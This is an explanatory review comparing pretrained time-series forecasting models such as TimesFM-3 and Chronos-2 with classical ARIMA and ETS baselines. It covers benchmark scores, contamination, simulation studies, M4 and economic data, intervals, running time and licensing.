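If the 90% quantile forecast is 120, an outcome of 130 gives a loss of 18 and an outcome of 110 gives a loss of 2. For the median (q = 0.5), the loss is the absolute error. Shchur and colleagues add up the losses for nine quantiles from 10% to 90%, after scaling them as in MASE. By this measure, Chronos-Bolt's error is 23% lower than the statistical combination's, compared with 12% by MASE. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from its estimates of uncertainty, which a comparison of point forecasts would miss.

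*Can Time-Series Foundation Models Perform Building Energy Management Tasks?* (Mulayim, Quan and colleagues, 2025) tested pretrained models on buildings' electricity use and indoor temperature, and the ranking there also depended on the measure. Models trained to reproduce the distribution of the data better captured its shape and peaks, while models trained to minimise the size of the errors had a lower root mean squared error. A manager who needs to know when demand will peak might therefore choose a different model from a manager who needs the most accurate average.

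### When neither family is a suitable baseline

Ordinary ARIMA and ETS models are too weak as the only baseline when the new method has information that they lack. If a retailer's new method receives prices and promotions, beating ETS may show only that promotions matter. On the 42 tasks in fev-bench with outside variables that change over time, Chronos-2's skill score, measured by quantile loss, was 47.0% with those variables and 40.9% without them. A regression that uses the same variables, with ARIMA errors if necessary, would be a fairer baseline. It would also be fairer for questions about interventions, such as what sales would be if the price fell by 10%, because a model of past sales alone cannot answer them.

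Standard ARIMA and ETS models do not suit every series. Croston's method is a more sensible baseline for spare parts that rarely sell. For data recorded every minute, the seasonal naive forecast or a regression with smooth daily and weekly curves can use cycles that AutoARIMA and AutoETS cannot. Neither ARIMA nor ETS describes changing volatility well, because the standard models assume that their errors, or their relative errors, have constant variance. A researcher forecasting the risk of a share price therefore needs a volatility model as the baseline.

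Very short series are also hard to model reliably. Jerome and Simon require at least 15 observations and one full seasonal cycle before they fit a classical model, and even that is too little to estimate a seasonal pattern reliably. For a product launched last month, the average sales of similar products at the same stage would be a better baseline than any model fitted to its own sales history.

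## Comparisons with pretrained forecasting models

A pretrained forecasting model is a neural network that its developers train once on many series. Users then apply it to new series without re-estimating its parameters. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, has 330 million parameters. It rescales a series' history, cuts it into patches of 32 observations and turns each patch into a vector. Twenty layers then combine these vectors, giving more weight to the parts of the history that matter most for the forecast. For each future step, the model outputs nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and the median serves as the point forecast. If a monthly history contains two high Decembers, the model can forecast a third because its training data contained many similar patterns, whereas ETS would have to estimate twelve seasonal effects from those two years.

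Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) trained Amazon's Chronos-2 model partly on artificial series from random autoregressive and exponential smoothing processes, so some of the patterns in its training data come from the classical families. A version trained only on artificial data had a skill score of 32.9% on fev-bench, compared with 28.9% for one trained only on real data and 35.2% for one trained on both.

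### Scores on fev-bench and GIFT-Eval

GIFT-Eval, the other widely used benchmark, has 97 tasks, with data recorded at intervals from ten seconds to a year and forecast horizons up to 900 steps. The table gives skill scores relative to the seasonal naive forecast, which scores zero. Meyer, Sole and colleagues reported the TimesFM-3 scores in *$t_0$* (September 2026), and the rest come from the October 2026 paper by Ansari and colleagues.

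| Method | fev-bench, MASE | fev-bench, quantile loss | GIFT-Eval, MASE | GIFT-Eval, quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | – | 48.7% | 33.3% | 54.4% |
| Chronos-2 | 35.5% | 47.3% | 30.2% | 51.4% |
| Statistical combination | 15.7% | 20.2% | −52.6% | 10.3% |
| AutoARIMA | 11.2% | 20.6% | −7.4% | 8.8% |
| AutoETS | 2.3% | −26.8% | −21.2% | −648.9% |

TimesFM-3's quantile loss on fev-bench is 35% lower than AutoARIMA's, and its MASE on GIFT-Eval is 38% lower. It leads the pretrained models on both benchmarks, as Google Research's *TimesFM-3* announcement also reports. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) regrouped the test series by eight structural features, and TimesFM-3 came first on at least five of them in every test set. *TW3Cast* (2026) reports that GIFT-Eval's public leaderboard had 129 complete entries on 14 September 2026, so the order at the top can change quickly.

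AutoETS's score of −648.9% means its quantile loss averaged 7.5 times that of the seasonal naive forecast. Its point forecasts were far less bad, so the likely cause is extremely wide prediction intervals on some tasks. For example, for Holt's method with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the standard deviation of the forecast error 900 steps ahead is about 1,570 times the one-step figure. The 95% confidence interval for AutoETS's score runs from −3,748% to −94%, which also suggests that a few extreme tasks dominate the score. Such tasks probably also dominate the combination's score of −52.6%, which is worse than those of AutoARIMA, AutoETS and Theta.

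Related series and known future values explain only a small part of the gap on fev-bench. Without them, Chronos-2's skill score falls by about four points.

The gap is much smaller on lower-frequency data. Ansari and colleagues report results for Chronos-Bench-II, a set of 27 tasks of which 15 are monthly, quarterly or yearly. Across all 27 tasks, Chronos-2's MASE is 9% lower than the statistical combination's, compared with 23% lower on fev-bench. The combination had the fourth-highest win rate of 16 methods, ahead of several pretrained models. Chronos-2's developers advise users with short monthly, quarterly or yearly series to compare the model with statistical methods.

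### Contamination

A pretrained model's training data may include the test data, a problem known as contamination. The model can then score well by reproducing what it has memorised. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) examined 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only about 6% had never appeared in the training data of any model, according to the summary by Ebrahim and colleagues. Even an overlap of 0.1% could change the mean absolute percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

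The 6% figure exaggerates the problem for any single model, because a dataset that one developer used for training may be new to another developer's model. fev-bench therefore tracks overlap separately for each model. For the benchmark's smaller version, Shchur and colleagues list an overlap of 30% for the pretrained model Moirai-2.0, 5% for TimesFM-2.5, and zero for Chronos-2, AutoARIMA and AutoETS.

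If a model's developers declare that they trained on a task's dataset, fev-bench replaces the model's score on that task with Chronos-Bolt's score. Meyer and colleagues declared eight such tasks for their model t0-alpha, and the rule lowered its skill score from 42.9% to 42.2%. But the rule depends on developers knowing and disclosing what they trained on.

Researchers can avoid the problem by generating new series or by using observations from after the model's training. Ebrahim and colleagues did both.

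### TimesFM-3 on 7,200 simulated series

The simulation combined nine known processes with four series lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), giving 36 scenarios. Each scenario had 200 series, and the methods forecast the next 12 values of each. The researchers fixed the main design and five hypotheses before producing any forecasts. They gave the classical methods the correct seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 received only the observations.

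| Process | Family that contains it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | ARIMA | No significant difference from AutoARIMA |
| ARMA(1,1) | ARIMA | AutoARIMA significantly better only with 200 observations |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | ARIMA | Best classical method slightly ahead at some lengths |
| Seasonal ARIMA | ARIMA | AutoARIMA 21–24% better with 48 observations or more |
| ETS(A,A,A) | ETS | AutoARIMA 4–12% better with 48 observations or more |
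| Level with a sudden jump | Neither | TimesFM-3 slightly better |
| Growth that levels off | Neither | Depends on the length |
| Intermittent demand | Neither | Depends on the error measure |
| AR(1) with changing volatility | ARIMA, for the mean only | No clear difference in point forecasts |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE in 16 of the 36 scenarios, AutoARIMA in 10 and the other classical methods in the remaining 10. TimesFM-3 was significantly better than AutoARIMA in 11 scenarios and significantly worse in 9. Its lead over the combination of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA was much larger, at 27 scenarios to 3.

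The largest difference between the methods was in their worst results. For each scenario, the researchers divided a method's average MASE by that of the most accurate method:

| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the two-cycle scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Combination | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
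| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

AutoARIMA is nearly as accurate as TimesFM-3 in the median scenario but sometimes fails badly. A firm with thousands of varied series and nobody to check them might prefer TimesFM-3, while an analyst with one well-understood series would gain little from it.

The other four pretrained models in the study were not as robust. Their worst ratios were 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. Of these, only TimesFM-2.5 did better than AutoARIMA, by a narrow margin.

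TimesFM-3's training data included artificial series, so it may have covered the same types of process as the simulations, although the simulated series themselves were new. The original simulations also used fixed parameters for each process. When the researchers drew the parameters at random and added outliers or more extreme shocks, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to between 1.49 and 1.56. Every classical method's worst ratio was still above 2.

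### When two seasonal cycles are too few

The classical family that contained the true model did badly on the shortest series, where the researchers had expected its advantage to be largest. On ETS(A,A,A) data with 24 monthly observations, AutoETS, which searches that family, had an average MASE of 3.03. The seasonal naive forecast, which repeats last year's values, averaged 1.14, and TimesFM-3 averaged 1.15.

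AutoETS failed because it did not choose a seasonal model for any of these 200 series. The seasonal pattern initially ranged from 10 below the level to 10 above it, while the random shocks had a standard deviation of only 2, so an analyst would probably have noticed the pattern on a plot. But in a short series, AICc heavily penalises a seasonal model's starting states. With 24 observations, ETS(A,A,A) would have to reduce the sum of squared errors by 99.5% to get a lower AICc than simple exponential smoothing.

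AutoARIMA had the same problem on seasonal ARIMA data. With two seasonal cycles of data, it never chose a seasonal model, and its average MASE was 2.28, compared with 1.32 for TimesFM-3. With four or more cycles, it could estimate the seasonal pattern and was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. Even the seasonal naive forecast beat TimesFM-3 on this process at every series length. Giving TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an extra input raised its error in seven of the eight seasonal scenarios.

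The study's main lesson is that a correctly specified model is useful only if the series is long enough to estimate it. Part of the difficulty is choosing the orders. When an ARIMA model was given the correct orders and had to estimate only its coefficients, it beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 scenarios with ARIMA data. The researchers do not interpret the scenario with the shortest seasonal series, because most of its fits failed to converge.

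### A faulty fit and a change of yardstick

One of AutoETS's worst results was due to the software used to run it. On seasonal ARIMA data with 96 observations, AutoETS had an average MASE of 2.41 in the Python package StatsForecast and 1.04 in the R package forecast. The Python version estimated a seasonal smoothing parameter γ close to zero, so its seasonal pattern hardly changed, whereas the R version estimated a high γ. TimesFM-3's MASE was 1.12, so AutoETS's error was more than twice that of TimesFM-3 with the Python package but 7% lower with the R package.

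A method's worst ratio also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. In one version of the simulation with random parameters, the classical methods had to test for seasonality instead of receiving the correct period. AutoARIMA's worst ratio fell from 2.12 to 1.58, almost the same as TimesFM-3's 1.55, but its forecasts in its worst scenario were no better. With only 24 observations in that scenario, the researchers treated every series as non-seasonal, so the seasonal naive forecast became a plain naive forecast and its MASE rose from 1.09 to 4.26. TimesFM-3 was then the best method, so AutoARIMA's MASE of 2.30 was compared with 1.45 instead of 1.09.

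### Longer horizons

TimesFM-3 lost its worst-case advantage when the researchers extended the horizon to 48 steps. Excluding the process that levels off, its worst ratio was 1.39 over steps 13 to 24, compared with 1.60 for AutoARIMA. Over steps 25 to 48, its worst ratio was 1.80, compared with 1.41. TimesFM-3 was still slightly closer to the best method in the median scenario.

Errors were larger for the process that levels off. With 200 observations, the series had already flattened near 200 when the forecasts began, and it stayed there. By step 48, the average forecast had fallen to 128 for TimesFM-3, 98 for TimesFM-2.5 and 146 for Chronos-2. TimesFM-3's MASE over all 48 steps was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 1.11 for the naive forecast. The researchers could not establish why the pretrained models forecast a decline, but users can catch this kind of error by comparing a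 long-range forecast with the latest level of the series.

### Prediction intervals

At the original 12-step horizon, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 81.4% of the true values on average. In a given scenario, its coverage typically differed from 80% by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for AutoARIMA and 10.1 for AutoETS. In the worst scenario, TimesFM-3's intervals contained only 58.3% of the true values.

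TimesFM-3 did particularly well after a jump in the level, which makes classical intervals much too wide. Its intervals were about half as wide and contained 83–89% of the true values. In the longer simulation, coverage fell at longer horizons for both methods, from 78.8% over the first 12 steps to 76.0% over steps 25 to 48 for TimesFM-3, and from 76.0% to 72.0% for AutoARIMA.

TimesFM-3 cannot produce a 95% interval directly because its outermost quantiles are 10% and 90%, whereas Chronos-2 can because it also forecasts the 1% and 99% quantiles.

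### Intermittent demand

The simulated product sold in 30% of periods, with an average sale of five units. The table gives the range of errors over the four series lengths. The scaled RMSE is the squared-error counterpart of MASE.

| Forecast | MASE | Scaled RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.67–0.72 | 0.79–0.83 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.81 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its quantiles | 0.92–1.00 | 0.69–0.76 |
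| Average of past demand | 0.92–0.98 | 0.69–0.74 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.92–1.00 | 0.70–0.77 |

TimesFM-3 appears far better than AutoARIMA when measured by MASE, but always forecasting zero scores even better. This is due to the difference between median and mean forecasts described in the previous section. When TimesFM-3 forecasts the mean, its squared errors are about the same as those of AutoARIMA and the historical average.

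TimesFM-3's quantile forecasts were about 15% more accurate than those of the general classical methods, whose normal distributions allow negative demand. But using the quantiles of past demand as the forecast was slightly more accurate than TimesFM-3 at every length. Demand in this simulation was independent from one period to the next, which is ideal for that simple method. Real demand may have patterns that a pretrained model can use.

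### M4 and recent economic data

Ebrahim and colleagues also tested the methods on 1,000 monthly series from M4, using the competition's original 18-month test period. They scored the published forecasts of the leading M4 entries on the same series:

| Method | OWA |
|---|---|
| M4 runner-up, a weighted combination of standard methods | 0.831 |
| M4 winner | 0.848 |
| TiRex | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
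| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Combination of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 0.868 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.891 |
| AutoETS | 0.900 |
| Naive2 | 1.000 |

TimesFM-3 was 3% better than AutoARIMA and 4% better than AutoETS, but less than 1% better than the simple combination. The runner-up in the M4 competition, a combination that includes ARIMA and ETS, had the best score.

The sample somewhat favours classical methods because it contains only series with at least 120 observations before the test period. Contamination could favour the pretrained models. Ansari and colleagues list M4's monthly series among the data they used to train Chronos-2, although TimesFM-3's documented training data exclude them.

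The researchers then repeated the test with shortened histories. These are the average MASE figures:

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 |
| Combination | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| AutoETS | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.966 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 |

AutoARIMA's error was 12% higher than TimesFM-3's with two years of data, but only 1% higher with the full history. The combination matched TimesFM-3 once it had four years. Estimating a seasonal pattern from two cycles is therefore a problem in real data too, although a less severe one than in the simulation.

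To test the methods on data that the models could not have memorised, the researchers used 101 monthly US economic series. They gave each method the 20 years of data up to December 2024 and had it forecast January 2025 to June 2026. TimesFM-3's documented web data end in 2023. AutoARIMA had the lowest average MASE, at 0.540. The combination and TiRex followed, both at 0.556, and TimesFM-3 had 0.607.

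The difference between AutoARIMA and TimesFM-3 was not statistically significant, and their median errors were close, at 0.411 and 0.426. TimesFM-3's average error was higher partly because it extended recent movements, such as the 2024 fall in short-term interest rates, too far in a few series. All the forecasts started from the same month, so the result could be different in another period. Still, TimesFM-3 did not have the large lead over AutoARIMA on these series that it had on GIFT-Eval.

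### How much data classical methods need

Jerome and Simon looked for the break-even point, the smallest amount of training data with which a classical method matches the best pretrained model. They compared six pretrained models from the Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama families with seasonal naive, ETS, ARIMA and XGBoost on 30 datasets. They fitted the classical models to 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training data. When forecasting, every method could use the history before the test window, up to its own limit, so the smaller fractions reduced only the data used to fit the classical models.

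The pretrained models won at every training size on 16 datasets. A classical method caught up with 5% of the data or less on six datasets, and needed between 20% and 100% on the other eight. The amount of data at break-even ranged from 21 observations to more than 22,000. With all the training data, the best pretrained model was ahead on 18 of the 30 datasets. These are some of the MASE figures:

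| Dataset | Best pretrained model | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza-like illness, weekly | 1.77 | 2.76 (ETS) |
| Australian electricity, half-hourly | 0.34 | 0.74 (XGBoost) |
| Road traffic, hourly | 0.43 | 0.70 (seasonal naive) |
| Exchange rates, daily | 1.74 | 1.62 (seasonal naive) |
| Hospital data, monthly | 1.22 | 0.83 (ETS) |
| M3, monthly | 2.06 | 0.60 (ARIMA) |

The six datasets where classical methods caught up early were mostly smooth and persistent, with small changes from one observation to the next. Simple extrapolation works well on such series and needs little data. With all the data, ARIMA was the best classical method on 11 datasets, seasonal naive on seven, and ETS and XGBoost on six each.

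The limits on history and seasonal period described in the previous section probably account for some of the pretrained models' wins. At least three of the 16 datasets that the pretrained models dominated have cycles longer than ARIMA and ETS could use, including the influenza data, which has a 52-week cycle.

The researchers also reduced each large collection to a single series, usually by averaging up to 50 of its members, and tested it on at most five forecast windows. ARIMA's large win on M3 therefore comes from one averaged series and is little evidence of how it would perform on the 1,428 monthly series in that competition.

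Jerome and Simon suggest starting with a pretrained model if a series has fewer than 700 training observations and noticeable seasonality. For all other series, they recommend a small trial. Ten of their datasets met the two conditions. With less than 20% of the history, classical methods did worse than pretrained models on four datasets and had too little data to fit on the other six. With all the data, classical methods did better on four of the ten. Jerome and Simon chose the threshold of 700 using the same datasets, so it needs testing on others.

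### German consumer prices

Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with AutoARIMA and AutoETS on 110 components of Germany's consumer price index between 2021 and 2025. Chronos-2 was about as accurate as the two classical methods when it forecast each component separately. When it forecast related components together, such as different kinds of food, it beat AutoETS in most cases at both 3-month and 12-month horizons.

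Chronos-2's advantage here came from information in related series, which standard ARIMA and ETS models cannot use. The comparison also included a Bayesian vector autoregression, a classical model that forecasts several series jointly and is a closer match for this use of Chronos-2.

### Running time and licences

Pretrained models can be faster than some classical ones. Ebrahim and colleagues timed both kinds on 200 seasonal series of 96 observations. AutoARIMA took 2.4 seconds per series and AutoETS 0.11 seconds, each on one processor core. TimesFM-3 took 0.025 seconds on a consumer graphics card and 0.047 seconds on an ordinary processor with 12 threads. At these speeds, 100,000 series would take AutoARIMA about 5.5 hours on 12 cores, TimesFM-3 about 1.3 hours on the same processor and AutoETS 15 minutes.

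Further training a pretrained model on the user's own data takes more computation and seldom helps much. When Jerome and Simon trained a small set of added parameters on each dataset, the median improvement was 0.6%. The error fell by more than 5% on three of the 30 datasets and rose by more than 5% on 11. The results were worst on short series.

Licensing may matter more to a firm than speed. TimesFM-3's published weights are for non-commercial use only, so a firm would need a separate licence to use them commercially. The licences for Chronos-2, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM-2.5 allow commercial use, but all three models had larger worst-case errors than TimesFM-3 in the simulation.
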